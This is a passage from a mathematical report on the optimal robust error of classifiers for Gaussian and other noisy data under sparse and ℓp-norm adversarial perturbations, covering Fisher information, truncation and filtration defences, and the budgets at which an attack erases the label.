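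The limit of the standard error is Φ̄(c√I), where I is a number called the Fisher information of the noise.

### Fisher information and the standard error

Fisher information measures how easily one can detect a small shift of a distribution. Suppose the noise moves slightly to the right. Its density rises at some points and falls at others, and the relative rate of change at z is the score,

s(z) = −q′(z)/q(z).

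The Fisher information is the average squared score:

I = ∫ q′(z)²/q(z) dz.

For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the score is z itself and I = 1.

With no adversary, the best classifier computes the log-likelihood ratio of each feature,

L_i = log[ q(x_i − μ) / q(x_i + μ) ],

adds up the d ratios and answers with the sign of the total. A positive L_i is evidence for class +1. On an input of class +1 we have x_i = μ + z_i, so L_i = log q(z_i) − log q(z_i + 2μ). Since μ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

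L_i = 2μ·s(z_i) + 2μ²·s′(z_i) + a remainder of order μ³.

We now sum over the d features, with μ = c/√d. The first terms sum to 2c/√d times the sum of the scores. The scores have mean 0 and variance I, so by the central limit theorem this part tends to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 4c²I. The second terms sum to 2c² times the sample average of s′(z_i), which tends to 2c²I because the mean of s′ is also I. The remainders sum to a term of order 1/√d, which vanishes as d grows.

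The total therefore tends to N(2c²I, 4c²I). Its mean is c√I standard deviations above zero, so the classifier errs with probability Φ̄(c√I). By symmetry, the error probability is the same for class −1.

Logistic noise looks much like normal noise but has heavier tails. At scale 1 its score is tanh(z/2), so I = 1/3, and with c = 1 the formula gives a limiting standard error of 0.282. Cauchy noise has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist. At scale 1 its score is 2z/(1 + z²), so I = 1/2, and the limiting error at the same c is 0.240. For normal noise it is 0.159. These differences partly reflect the choice of units, since doubling the width of any noise divides I by four.

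### Why the classifier truncates evidence instead of features

Adding up the raw features works for normal noise because L_i = 2μx_i in that case. For Cauchy noise, the sum is nearly useless even without an adversary. The average of d independent Cauchy variables is as widely spread as a single one, so at d = 10,000 and c = 1 the sign of the sum is wrong 49.7% of the time.

The log-likelihood ratio depends on the shape of the noise. The table below is for d = 10,000 and c = 1, where μ = 0.01. It includes Laplace noise, which has density ½e^(−|z|) and a sharp peak at zero.

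| Noise | L_i at x = 1 | L_i at x = 3 | L_i at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.06 | 20 |
| Logistic | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Laplace | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cauchy | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.00004 |

A value of 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence for class +1 under normal noise, but under Cauchy noise such values occur almost equally often in both classes, so the best classifier gives them almost no weight.

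The robust classifier of Delgosha and colleagues truncates the sum of these ratios. Overwriting a feature changes only its own ratio, so the lemma from the Gaussian case still applies: the truncated sum after the attack differs from the full sum before it by at most 8k times the largest original |L_i|.

That largest ratio is close to 2c/√d times the largest score among the d noise values. If the largest score grows no faster than (log d)^γ for some γ, the attack moves the sum by at most a constant times k(log d)^γ/√d. At k = d^(1/2−δ), this bound is a constant times (log d)^γ/d^δ, which tends to zero because any positive power of d eventually outgrows any power of log d. The spread of the sum stays at 2c√I, so the attack can succeed only on inputs whose sum was already very close to zero or on the wrong side of it, and the extra error tends to zero.

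Truncation is unnecessary for three of the four kinds of noise in the table. The logistic, Laplace and Cauchy scores never exceed 1 in size, so altering one feature can move the ordinary sum of ratios by at most about 4c/√d. The classifier that is best without an adversary therefore tolerates any budget that is small compared with √d. A single change can defeat the ordinary sum only when the noise has an unbounded score, as normal noise does.

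When the score is unbounded, clipping each ratio at a threshold is again an alternative to truncation. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) describe a 1965 result of Huber's in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. If an adversary may replace the distribution of each observation with any other within a given total variation distance, the best test sums clipped log-likelihood ratios, with thresholds that depend on the two distributions and on that distance.

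### An attack built from a coupling

In the other half of the proof, the adversary hides the label one feature at a time. Let X₊ be a feature drawn as in class +1 and X₋ a feature drawn as in class −1. Under a maximal coupling, the two differ with probability TV, the total variation distance between q(x − μ) and q(x + μ). Let W be their common value when they are equal and 0 when they differ. This definition does not use the label of the actual input, so W is independent of that label.

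The adversary has only one real feature x and its label, not a pair of features, so he draws W from its conditional distribution given x and the label. The resulting rule for keeping or overwriting a feature is the same as in the Gaussian attack, except that he overwrites with 0 instead of a random number. The zeros show exactly which features he overwrote, but this does not help the classifier because zeros are equally common in both classes.

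The remaining question is how many features he overwrites. The average number is d·TV, and the proof bounds TV by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a feature drawn from class +1. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(D/2). In the expansion of L_i, the first-order term averages to zero and the second-order term to 2μ²I, so D is close to 2c²I/d. Hence

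TV ≤ about c√I/√d,

and the average number of changes is at most about c√I·√d.

As before, the adversary leaves an input alone if the attack would need more than k changes, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most about c√I·√d/k. The number of changes equals the number of zeros, which has the same distribution for both labels, so knowing that an input is within the budget reveals nothing either. On all such inputs the classifier can only guess, and therefore

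L\*(k) ≥ about ½(1 − c√I·√d/k).

At k = d^(1/2+δ) the right-hand side tends to 1/2. In fact the argument works for any budget that outgrows √d, however slowly.

### What the four conditions do

The first condition requires q to be positive everywhere and three times continuously differentiable, with finite Fisher information. Because q is positive, no feature value can rule out a label. The condition also requires q′ and q″ to integrate to zero, which makes the average score zero and the average of s′ equal to I. Both integrals are zero if q and q′ tend to zero in the tails.

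The second condition requires the third derivative of log q to have a finite average size, even when its value at each noise term is replaced by the largest value nearby. This makes the remainder in the Taylor expansion vanish, which is used in the proof to find the limit of the standard error. The third condition sets a similar bound on the square of the second derivative. It keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence of order 1/d in the attack, and in the defence it controls the second-order part of the largest log-likelihood ratio. The fourth condition is that, with probability tending to 1, the largest score grows no faster than a power of log d, so that no unaltered feature carries too much weight. Only the defence needs this condition, since the attack works under the first and third alone.

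Delgosha and colleagues verify all four for densities proportional to e^(ψ(z)), where ψ is a polynomial of even degree with a negative leading coefficient. ψ has degree 2 for the normal density and degree 4 for a density proportional to e^(−z⁴). For degree 2n, the largest of d noise values grows at most like (log d)^(1/(2n)), and the score is a polynomial of degree 2n − 1, so the largest score grows at most like (log d)^(1−1/(2n)). This is √(log d) for normal noise and (log d)^(3/4) for degree 4. Truncation does slightly worse when the tails are thinner, because a rare large value is stronger evidence.

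Cauchy noise is not in this family, and it doesn't fit the paper's description of the noise as having mean zero, but the proof never uses the mean. The Cauchy density is smooth and positive, and its score and the score's derivatives are bounded, so all four conditions hold and the theorem applies. The theorem applies to logistic noise for the same reasons.

Laplace noise fails the first condition because its density has a corner at zero. The conclusion still holds, as a direct calculation made here shows. For |x| > μ, the log-likelihood ratio is 2μ times the sign of x, so the best classifier is in effect a majority vote of the signs. Correct votes now lead by c√d on average, so by the same reasoning as in the Gaussian case the robust error of the vote tends to

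Φ̄(c − 2k/√d).

An adversary who uses k changes to flip the signs of randomly chosen correct votes forces this same error on every classifier, for k up to 0.5c√d. So the majority vote is the best rule for every k up to the point where the label can no longer be recovered. Laplace noise has no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, unlike normal noise, where one appears when k is a fixed multiple of √d.

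### How the constant depends on the shape of the noise

The theorem fixes the exponent 1/2 but not the number of changes. For noise that is symmetric with a single peak at zero, that number is easy to calculate. The total variation distance in one feature is the probability that the noise falls between −μ and μ, which is close to 2μ·q(0). As in the Gaussian case, the cheapest attack changes half that share of the features, and the majority vote survives any smaller budget. The label-erasing budget is therefore

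c·q(0)·√d

in the limit. To compare different kinds of noise fairly, one can choose c so that each has the same standard error, 0.159, which means c = 1/√I. The last column below, calculated here, uses that choice.

| Noise | Fisher information | Standard error at c = 1 | Label-erasing budget at standard error 0.159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 0.159 | 0.50√d |
| Cauchy | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.45√d |
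| Logistic | 0.33 | 0.282 | 0.43√d |
| Normal | 1 | 0.159 | 0.40√d |
| Proportional to e^(−z⁴) | 4.06 | 0.022 | 0.27√d |

The coefficient is half the ratio of the score's average size to its root-mean-square size. An average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square, so the coefficient is at most 0.5. Laplace noise reaches this maximum because its score always has size 1, which means every feature carries equally strong evidence. When the evidence is concentrated in fewer features, the adversary needs fewer changes because it can attack only those.

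Raising the degree of the polynomial strengthens this effect. A density proportional to e^(−z¹⁰⁰) is almost flat between −1 and 1 and drops steeply at the ends. Nearly all the evidence comes from features close to those ends. The theorem still applies, but the coefficient falls to about 0.05. In the limit of infinite degree, the noise becomes uniform on [−1, 1] and the threshold no longer grows as √d.

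### Uniform noise

The results for uniform noise are also this report's own calculation. A feature of class +1 lies between −1 + μ and 1 + μ, and a feature of class −1 lies between −1 − μ and 1 − μ. Where the two intervals overlap, both classes have the same density, so the feature's value carries no information about the label. A value above 1 − μ can come only from class +1, and a value below −1 + μ only from class −1. Each feature therefore reveals the label with probability μ.

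Without an adversary, the best classifier looks for a revealing feature and guesses if there is none. Its error is ½(1 − μ)^d. If μ were c/√d, as in the theorem, this would collapse as features are added, and at d = 10,000 and c = 1 it would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. To keep the standard error fixed, the signal has to shrink much faster, as μ = c/d. The error then tends to

e^(−c)/2,

which is 0.159 when c = 1.148. However large d is, only about c features on average reveal the label, and their number N follows a Poisson distribution with mean c in the limit.

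An adversary can overwrite a revealing feature with an uninformative value or with one that indicates the wrong class. Suppose k = 1 and an input of class +1 has two revealing features. The adversary can change one of them to indicate class −1, which leaves one feature indicating each class. He can produce the same input from a member of class −1 that has revealing features in the same two positions and matches the first input everywhere else. In general, he can make such a pair identical whenever N ≤ 2k, so by the pairing argument the robust error is at least half the probability that N ≤ 2k.

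A classifier achieves this bound by answering +1 if more than k features seem to prove class +1, and −1 otherwise. The adversary cannot fake that many, so the classifier never errs on class −1. On class +1 it fails only if N ≤ 2k, since otherwise at least k + 1 genuine pieces of evidence survive the attack. The optimal robust error is therefore ½P(N ≤ 2k).

| Altered features | Optimal robust error, c = 1.148 |
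|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.497 |

The table holds in the limit of high dimension, so changing a single feature out of a million brings the best classifier's accuracy most of the way down to chance. Any attack budget that grows with d, however slowly, reduces accuracy to chance. Under normal noise with the same standard error, the best classifier can tolerate hundreds of changes at d = 1,000,000 before its accuracy falls to chance.

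Uniform noise violates the first condition because its density is zero outside an interval and jumps at the ends. Its Fisher information cannot be defined, a known difficulty with noise confined to an interval or a half-line. *Limiting behavior of relative Rényi entropy in a non-regular location shift family* proposes a substitute for Fisher information in such cases.

### A rule of thumb, and where it overestimates

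In the conference version of their paper, Delgosha and colleagues state that their attack needs d·TV changes on average, where TV is the total variation distance between the two classes in a single feature. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the label-erasing budget is of order d·TV. TV is of order 1/√d for smooth noise, which gives a budget of order √d, and c/d for uniform noise, which gives a constant budget.

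Both kinds of noise have the same standard error but very different total variation distances, because the standard error depends on the Hellinger distance H instead. For two densities p and r, H² is the integral of (√p − √r)². The number of independent observations needed to tell two distributions apart is of order 1/H², a known result that Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) build on in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. The d features of an input are independent observations, so H² must be of order 1/d if the standard error stays fixed strictly between 0 and 1/2.

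The two distances satisfy TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV, an inequality that Vallinayagam and colleagues also use. At a fixed standard error, d·TV therefore lies between order 1 and order √d. Uniform noise is at the bottom of this range, with H² = 2TV, and smooth noise is at the top. About d·TV changes are always enough to erase the label. So if the features are independent and identically distributed and the standard error stays fixed, no noise can push the threshold above order √d, which is the order it reaches with Gaussian noise.

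As an estimate, though, the rule can be much too high. Suppose the noise has a semicircular density over [−1, 1], which falls to zero continuously at the ends but with infinite slope. H² then grows as μ^1.5, compared with μ² for smooth noise and μ for uniform noise. *On optimal designs for non-regular models* (2018) calls this exponent the index of regularity. To keep the standard error fixed, μ must be of order d^(−2/3), and TV is of the same order, so the rule gives a label-erasing budget of order d^(1/3). But almost all the evidence comes from a few features very close to the ends of the interval, so most of those d^(1/3) changes would go to features that hardly matter. The adversary can hide the label by flipping signs only among the few features near the ends, with any budget that grows with d, just as for uniform noise.

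For smooth noise the rule is accurate because the evidence is spread over so many features that a simple vote stays accurate under any smaller budget. A guarantee that holds for every pair of distributions has to be much weaker. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that altering up to a fraction H²/9 of the observations raises the number of observations needed by at most a constant factor. When H² is of order 1/d, that fraction is a bounded number of features, however large d is.

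They also show that the difficulty can rise suddenly beyond that point. In their example, an observation takes one of three values. The first two are almost equally common in both classes, while the third has probability 2f in one class and never occurs in the other. If the adversary can alter a fraction f of the observations, he can make the third value equally common in both classes, and the classifier needs on the order of 1/f² observations to tell the classes apart. If he can alter only half that fraction, the classifier needs only on the order of 1/f.

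## Features of unequal strength

In every problem so far, all features carry the same amount of evidence. Suppose now that the noise is Gaussian again and the features are still independent, but feature i has its own mean yμ_i and its own standard deviation σ_i. Call ν_i = |μ_i|/σ_i the strength of the feature. With no adversary, the lowest possible error is

Φ̄(√(ν₁² + … + ν_d²)).

To keep this at 0.159 for every d, let the squared strengths add up to 1, so that ν_i² is feature i's share of the squared signal.

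### Strong features are cheap targets

When the features were equally strong, the adversary could hide a feature of small strength ν with the fewest changes by changing it with probability about 0.4ν. The same method works when each feature has its own ν. Hiding the feature removes ν² from the squared signal, so each change removes about 2.5ν on average. Changing a feature ten times as strong as another therefore removes ten times as much of the squared signal per change.

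In the extreme case, one feature has strength 1 and the others are pure noise. The adversary can then remove all information about the label by replacing that one feature with 0, even if the input has a million features.

In a less extreme case, one feature holds half of the squared signal, so its strength is 0.707, and a very large number of equally weak features share the other half. The adversary may change one feature. With the weak features fixed, if the classifier's answer depends on the strong feature, the adversary can change that feature to produce the wrong answer for either class. If the answer is the same for every value of the strong feature, it is wrong for only one class. The most robust classifier therefore ignores the strong feature, and its error is Φ̄(√0.5), about 0.240.

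Truncation alone does not achieve this. A truncated sum that keeps the strong feature has a robust error of about 0.29 in the limit of many weak features. The adversary overwrites the strong feature when it points to the true class. If noise has already made it point to the wrong class, the adversary instead gives another feature an extreme value, which truncation discards while the misleading strong feature stays in the sum.

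Ignoring the strong feature raises the error on unaltered inputs to 0.240, compared with 0.159 for the classifier that uses every feature. The error stays near 0.240 for every budget that is small compared with √d, because the remaining features are equally weak.

### FilTrun

Delgosha and colleagues call the removal of vulnerable features filtration. Their classifier, FilTrun, combines it with truncation. It needs to know the budget k, the means μ, the covariance matrix Σ and a set F of features to keep. When it receives an input x′, it takes four steps:

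1. Discard every feature outside F, leaving the shorter vectors x′_F and μ_F and the matrix Σ_F.
2. Compute the weights w = Σ_F⁻¹μ_F, which would be the best weights for these features if there were no adversary.
3. Multiply each remaining feature by its weight, discard the k largest and k smallest products, and add up the rest.
4. Answer with the sign of the total.

For independent features, the weight of feature i is simply μ_i/σ_i². The hard part is choosing F. One option is to choose the set that minimises an upper bound on the error,

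1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( N − 16k√(2 log d)·M/N ),

where M is the largest strength in F and N is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths in F. A strong feature raises N, which helps, but it can also raise M, which hurts. There are 2^d possible sets, but only d of them need checking. Once we have chosen the strongest feature to keep, keeping all the weaker ones as well raises N without raising M, so the best set always consists of everything below some cutoff.

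The 2021 paper illustrates this with one feature of strength d^(−1/3) among features whose strengths are all close to d^(−1/2). At d = 1,000,000, the strong feature has strength 0.01 and the others have strength of about 0.001. If the classifier keeps the strong feature, M = d^(−1/3), and the bound guarantees no loss of accuracy in the limit only for budgets up to about d^(1/3), or 100. If it drops the feature, M falls to about d^(−1/2) and the guarantee extends to about d^(1/2), or 1,000, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Dropping the feature loses almost no accuracy, because it holds only 0.01% of the squared signal.

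In this example, the bound is too pessimistic to support the conclusion of Delgosha and colleagues that the strong feature can do more harm than good. It multiplies k by the largest strength, as though the adversary could attack k features that strong, but there is only one. As in the equal-feature case, an attack can make the truncated sum lose at most its 2k largest terms. Only one of these can come from the strong feature, and that term shrinks to zero as d grows. A truncated sum that keeps the feature therefore also tolerates any budget that is small compared with √(d/log d). Filtration is necessary only when the strong features together hold a substantial part of the signal, as in the example where one feature holds half of it.

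### How much signal a budget can remove

To find the optimal robust error for any set of strengths, sort the features from strongest to weakest. For a given c between 0 and 1, take the smallest number of top features that together hold a share of at least c² of the squared signal, and let K be the sum of their strengths (not squared). Delgosha and colleagues prove two bounds:

L\*(K/log d) ≤ 1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( √(1 − c²) − 16√2/√((1 − c²)·log d) )

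L\*(K·log d) ≥ Φ̄(√(1 − c²)) − 1/log d

So, up to logarithmic factors, removing a share c² of the squared signal takes K changes, and the error is then Φ̄(√(1 − c²)).

The lower bound comes from applying the density-ratio attack only to the top features. The attack changes feature i with probability at most 0.798ν_i, so it makes at most 0.798K changes on average. The classifier must then rely on the other features, which hold at most 1 − c² of the squared signal.

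For the upper bound, FilTrun discards all the top features except the weakest, which becomes the strongest feature left and has strength M. Each top feature has strength at least M, so K·M is at most the sum of the squared strengths of the top features, which is at most 1. If the budget is K/log d, the product of the budget and M is therefore at most 1/log d. The damage term in FilTrun's error bound contains this product multiplied by √(log d), so it still tends to zero.

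The same reasoning gives a simple rule for choosing F, which is to discard features, starting with the strongest, as long as the discarded strengths add up to less than k·log d.

The two budgets differ by a factor of (log d)², which is about 190 at d = 1,000,000. If we write the budget as k = d^α and compare only the exponents α, this factor disappears in the limit. The error as a function of α can then have very different shapes. If the whole signal is spread evenly over m of the d features, each has strength 1/√m, and K is √m when c = 1. The error therefore jumps from 0.159 to 1/2 near √m changes, regardless of the number of useless features. With a million features of which 10,000 are useful, the threshold is of order 100 instead of 1,000. If half the signal is in one feature and half is spread over the rest, the error rises to 0.240 at once and stays there until it jumps to 1/2 near √d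 changes.

### Why the exponent cannot exceed 1/2

The equal-feature problem is the best case for the defender. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(ν₁ + … + ν_d)² ≤ d·(ν₁² + … + ν_d²) = d.

The strengths therefore add up to at most √d, and reach √d only if they are all equal. Hiding the label completely takes about as many changes as the sum of the strengths, so no distribution of the signal can protect the classifier against a budget of d^α with α above 1/2.

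We can also remove the logarithm, although the paper does not do so. The sign-flipping attack changes feature i with probability at most 0.399ν_i, so a budget slightly above 0.399√d erases the label in the limit, whatever the strengths are.

This ceiling depends on the fixed standard error and, as in the equal-feature case, is higher when the features are stronger. The exponent can be as low as 0, for example when only one feature is informative.

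### A signal that disappears gradually

Delgosha and colleagues construct an example in which the error has no jump. They divide the features into n blocks of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 2^(n−1), for a total of d = 2^n − 1 features. Each block has 1/n of the squared signal, split equally among its features. A feature in a block of size s therefore has strength 1/√(ns), and the strengths in the block sum to √(s/n).

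The first m blocks hold a share c² = m/n of the squared signal. Their strengths add up to

K = (1/√n)·(√2^m − 1)/(√2 − 1).

The factor √2^m dominates this formula. Since 2^n is close to d, it equals about d^(m/2n), or d^(c²/2). A budget of d^α therefore removes a share c² = 2α of the squared signal, and for α between 0 and 1/2 the optimal robust error tends to

Φ̄(√(1 − 2α)).

The preprint gives Φ̄(1 − 2α) instead, as does the manuscript by Delgosha and colleagues for the journal version. The version with the square root is right, because it follows from their general result with c² = 2α. Both formulas give 0.159 at α = 0 and 1/2 at α = 1/2, but the preprint's formula is too high in between. At α = 1/4, it gives 0.309 instead of 0.240.

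| Budget | Share of squared signal removed | Optimal robust error in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| d^(1/8) | 25% | 0.193 |
| d^(1/4) | 50% | 0.240 |
| d^(3/8) | 75% | 0.309 |
| d^(0.45) | 90% | 0.376 |
| d^(1/2) | 100% | 0.500 |

Without filtration, the classifier truncates the sum over all features and fails as soon as k is large compared with log d. This happens because the strongest features have large terms, and there are enough of them to make up most of the 2k terms that truncation removes. To withstand d^α changes, FilTrun has to discard the blocks up to a size of about d^(2α).

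Those blocks contain real information, so robustness reduces accuracy. A classifier designed to withstand d^(1/4) changes misclassifies 24.0% of inputs even when nobody attacks it, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier without an adversary. No other design avoids this loss in the limit. Suppose the large blocks point to class −1 but the small blocks correctly indicate +1. The adversary can produce nearly the same input from a member of class −1 by altering its small blocks. Class −1 is more common among inputs with these large blocks, so a classifier that answers +1 loses more robustness than it gains.

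Convergence to these limits is slow. With 20 blocks, d is 1,048,575 and d^(1/4) is 32. The optimal robust error against 32 changes is at least 0.27, while the limiting formula gives 0.240. In the formula, 32 changes remove only the first ten blocks, which hold half of the signal. The strengths in those blocks add up to only 16.7, so the sign-flipping attack can hide them with about 7 changes on average. Hiding the first 13 blocks takes about 19 changes on average and very rarely more than 32.

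The rule for choosing F, by contrast, is too cautious at this size. To protect against a single change, it discards the 732 strongest features, which raises the error on unaltered inputs to 0.234. A better classifier multiplies each standardised feature by its strength, clips the result to between −0.03 and 0.03, and adds up the clipped values. A strong feature then has no more influence than a weak one with an unusually large value, so the classifier doesn't need to discard it. Its robust error against one change is about 0.20, by a normal approximation.

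### Choosing the weights by optimisation

FilTrun requires a separate decision about which features to keep. Beliaev and colleagues instead consider all truncated linear classifiers, which multiply the features by any fixed weights, discard the k largest and k smallest products, and output the sign of the sum of the rest. A weight of zero removes a feature, so for independent features this family includes FilTrun, except when F is so small that truncation would discard everything. The designer looks for the weights with the lowest robust error at budget k, and some of these will be zero if removing features helps.

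Their theorem compares two budgets for a given error level e between 0.159 and 1/2. Let k\*(e) be the largest budget at which some classifier of any kind has a robust error of at most e, and let k_T(e) be the largest budget at which some truncated linear classifier does. The proof shows that, for independent Gaussian features,

k_T( e + √(2/log d) ) ≥ [ t/(16·log² d) ] · k\*( e − 1/log d ),

where t is the number for which Φ̄(t) = e. Optimised truncated classifiers therefore withstand nearly the largest possible budget, if "nearly" allows for a factor of order log² d and a small increase in the error. As powers of d, the two budgets are the same in the limit, and the size of the discrepancy does not depend on how the signal is distributed over the features.

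The proof takes the weights that are best without an adversary, sets those of the strongest features to zero and shows that this choice is good enough. The optimal weights can only do better, so the proof does not have to find them. The lower bound on the error of all other classifiers comes from the 2021 attack.

The inequality never applies at practical sizes. It requires e to lie between 0.159 + 1/log d and 1/2 − √(2/log d), and no such e exists until d reaches nearly seven billion. The main cause is the same loose probability bound as in the equal-feature theorem.

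The theorem also assumes that the designer has found the best weights for the known means and variances. Beliaev and colleagues use the theorem to motivate adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attack has altered. This training searches for good weights only approximately, and the theorem does not guarantee that it finds them.

### Correlated noise

When the noise in different features is correlated, the upper and lower bounds no longer agree. Let R be the matrix of correlations between the noise in each pair of features, and let ζ be its smallest eigenvalue. This is the variance of the noise in its quietest direction, after each feature has been scaled to variance 1. Independent features have ζ = 1, and correlation makes ζ smaller. Let u_i = |μ_i|/√Σ_ii be the strength of feature i on its own. Delgosha and colleagues prove that

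L\*( (u₁ + … + u_d)·log d/√ζ ) ≥ 1/2 − 1/log d.

The proof replaces the correlated noise with independent noise of variance ζ in every feature. This makes the classifier's problem easier, because the original noise equals the new noise plus extra noise that is independent of it. A classifier that receives the less noisy input could add the extra noise itself and then classify as before, and altering k features before this addition has the same effect as altering them afterwards. The lower bound for independent features then applies, with each strength u_i increased to u_i/√ζ.

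They also state that if the adversary hides only some of the features, the error is at least Φ̄(U) − 1/log d, where U² is the sum of the squared u_i over the features he leaves alone. Their proof gives only Φ̄(U/√ζ) − 1/log d, and the stated bound is false in general. Suppose that all the signal is in two features whose noise has correlation 0.75, with standardised means of 0.354 and −0.354 in class +1, so that ζ = 0.25. Subtracting one feature from the other cancels much of the noise, and the optimal standard error is 0.159. But if the adversary changes nothing, U is 0.5, so at d = 10,000 the stated bound would require an error of at least 0.200. This mistake does not affect the bound for hiding every feature, where U is zero.

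This lower bound can be very weak because it assumes that the noise in every direction is as small as in the least noisy one. Suppose that d − 2 independent features share the signal equally, and the other two contain only noise, with correlation 1 − 1/d between them. These two features don't affect the label-erasing budget, which is still of order √d. But they make ζ equal to 1/d, so the theorem requires a budget of about d·log d, which is more than the number of features.

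When the optimal standard error is Φ̄(1), the squares of the u_i add up to at most λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a budget of √(λ_max/λ_min)·√d·log d is then enough to erase the label, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of R. So if the correlations are mild enough that λ_max/λ_min stays bounded, √d remains the ceiling up to a logarithmic factor.

The upper bound has a different problem, which arises when features share noise. To cancel that noise, the best classifier without an adversary may give two features large weights of opposite sign, so altering one of them can greatly change the weighted sum. FilTrun's error bound includes an extra factor to account for this, the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix Σ̃_F^(1/2)·Σ_F^(−1/2), where Σ̃_F is the diagonal part of Σ_F. This factor has no simple relation to ζ, so the two bounds may not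 match.

Beliaev and colleagues give a more flexible upper bound, which holds for any weights w and any covariance matrix:

1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( [ w·μ − 8k(1 + √(2 log d))·B ] / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where B is the largest value of |w_i|·√Σ_ii. The designer can use it to balance noise cancellation, which reduces the denominator, against the damage that one altered feature can do, which grows with B. They prove that truncated linear classifiers are close to optimal only for independent features, however, and Delgosha and colleagues list the gap for correlated noise as an open problem.

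## Small changes to every feature: Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks

For Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack budget, the optimal robust error has an exact formula in every dimension, without the logarithms and loose constants that appear in the sparse case.

### The shortest distance to a permitted change

Let an input follow N(yμ, I), so that the noise in each feature is independent with standard deviation 1, and let the adversary add any vector of ℓp norm at most ε, for some p ≥ 1. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

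L\*(ε) = Φ̄(α), where α is the smallest value of ‖μ − z‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖_p ≤ ε.

α is the Euclidean distance from μ to the nearest permitted change. With no adversary, the only permitted change is zero, so α is the length of μ.

The proof gives an attack and a defence that lead to the same error probability. For the attack, let z be the permitted change nearest to μ. The adversary subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The altered classes follow N(μ − z, I) and N(−(μ − z), I), and the best classifier for them has error probability Φ̄(‖μ − z‖₂), which is Φ̄(α). The adversary needs to know only the label, because the same shift is used for every input in a class and for every classifier.

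The defence uses the linear classifier with weights w = μ − z, which outputs the sign of w·x. On an input of class +1, the adversary can lower w·x by at most w·z, because no permitted change goes further in the direction w than z does. If one did, a small step from z towards it would also be permitted, since the set of permitted changes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. That step would lead to a permitted change closer to μ than z, which contradicts the choice of z as the closest. Under the strongest attack, the score w·x therefore has mean w·μ − w·z = α² and standard deviation α, and the classifier fails with probability Φ̄(α).

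This argument fails for sparse budgets because they are not convex. The midpoint between a change to feature 1 and a change to feature 2 is a change to both, which a budget of k = 1 forbids. Without convexity, the two halves of the proof no longer agree. Linear classifiers fail against a single overwritten feature, as before, and a fixed shift is nearly useless to the adversary. With 10,000 equal features, removing the means of 40 of them lowers α only from 1 to 0.998. Good sparse attacks therefore depend on the input, and good defences are nonlinear, which Delgosha and colleagues call a crucial message of their work.

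The theorem holds not only for ℓp norms but for any closed convex set of changes that is symmetric about zero and contains a small ball around zero. The noise can have any covariance matrix Σ, and the distance to minimise is then √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)). According to *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020), a closely related quantity, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, governs how much accuracy a classifier loses by estimating μ from data.

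### The label-erasing budget for each norm

The adversary erases the label when α reaches zero, which happens once μ itself is a permitted change. The label-erasing budget is therefore ‖μ‖_p.

With d equal features and a total signal of 1, every feature has mean 1/√d, and

‖μ‖_p = d^(1/p − 1/2).

This is √d for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/√d for ℓ∞. A typical input is almost entirely noise, and the third column below gives its size in the same norm.

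| Attack | Label-erasing budget, d = 10,000 | Typical size of an input | Budget as a share of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 100 | 7,980 | 1.3% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| ℓ4 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.01 | 4 | 0.25% |

The four budgets look very different, but they all pay for the same attack, which moves each feature by 0.01 towards the other class.

The ℓ1 budget grows as √d, like the number of features that a sparse attack must change. The sign-flipping attack explains why the two match. It changes only about 0.4√d features, but it moves each of them a long way. Because every move is towards the other class, the attack's average ℓ1 size equals the total shift in the means, which is √d. Flipping 40 features out of 10,000 therefore uses the same ℓ1 budget on average as shifting all 10,000 by 0.01.

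Below the label-erasing budget, the formula is just as simple. If the adversary has a fraction t of that budget, he can subtract tμ, which leaves a signal of 1 − t. With equal features he can do no better, because the classifier that adds up the features loses at most t from its score. Hence, for every p ≥ 1,

L\*(t·‖μ‖_p) = Φ̄(1 − t).

A tenth of the budget raises the error from 0.159 to 0.184, and half of it raises the error to 0.309. At a fixed d, any positive budget raises the error. As d grows, the error tends to 0.159 only if t tends to zero, so the asymptotically tolerated budgets are those small compared with d^(1/p − 1/2).

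The error jumps suddenly here, as it does under sparse attack, where Delgosha and colleagues describe the jump as surprising. If the budget is d^a, the error tends to 0.159 when a is below 1/p − 1/2 and to 1/2 when a is above it. If the budget is instead a constant c times d^(1/p − 1/2), the error rises smoothly with c, as it also does under sparse attack.

### Why one per cent is enough

An input with 10,000 features has a Euclidean length of about 100, yet a change of length 1 can remove all evidence of its label. The length comes from noise in 10,000 directions, but the best classifier uses only one direction, along the line joining the two class means. Those means are 2 apart, so an adversary can erase the difference between the classes by shifting each one a distance of 1 along that line, to the midpoint.

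A change of length 1 in a random direction shifts the classifier's score by about 0.01, while the adversary's change of the same length shifts it by 1. A random change would need a length of about 100, as large as the input itself, to have a comparable effect. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still tolerate only a small adversarial budget.

### When the classes are far apart

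So far the signal had length 1. If the length is s, the optimal robust error under an ℓ2 attack is Φ̄(s − ε) for ε up to s. When s is large, the normal tail falls off so steeply that a small loss of signal multiplies the error. Since Φ̄(s) is close to e^(−s²/2)/(s√(2π)), the ratio of the two errors is

Φ̄(s − ε)/Φ̄(s) ≈ e^(sε − ε²/2)

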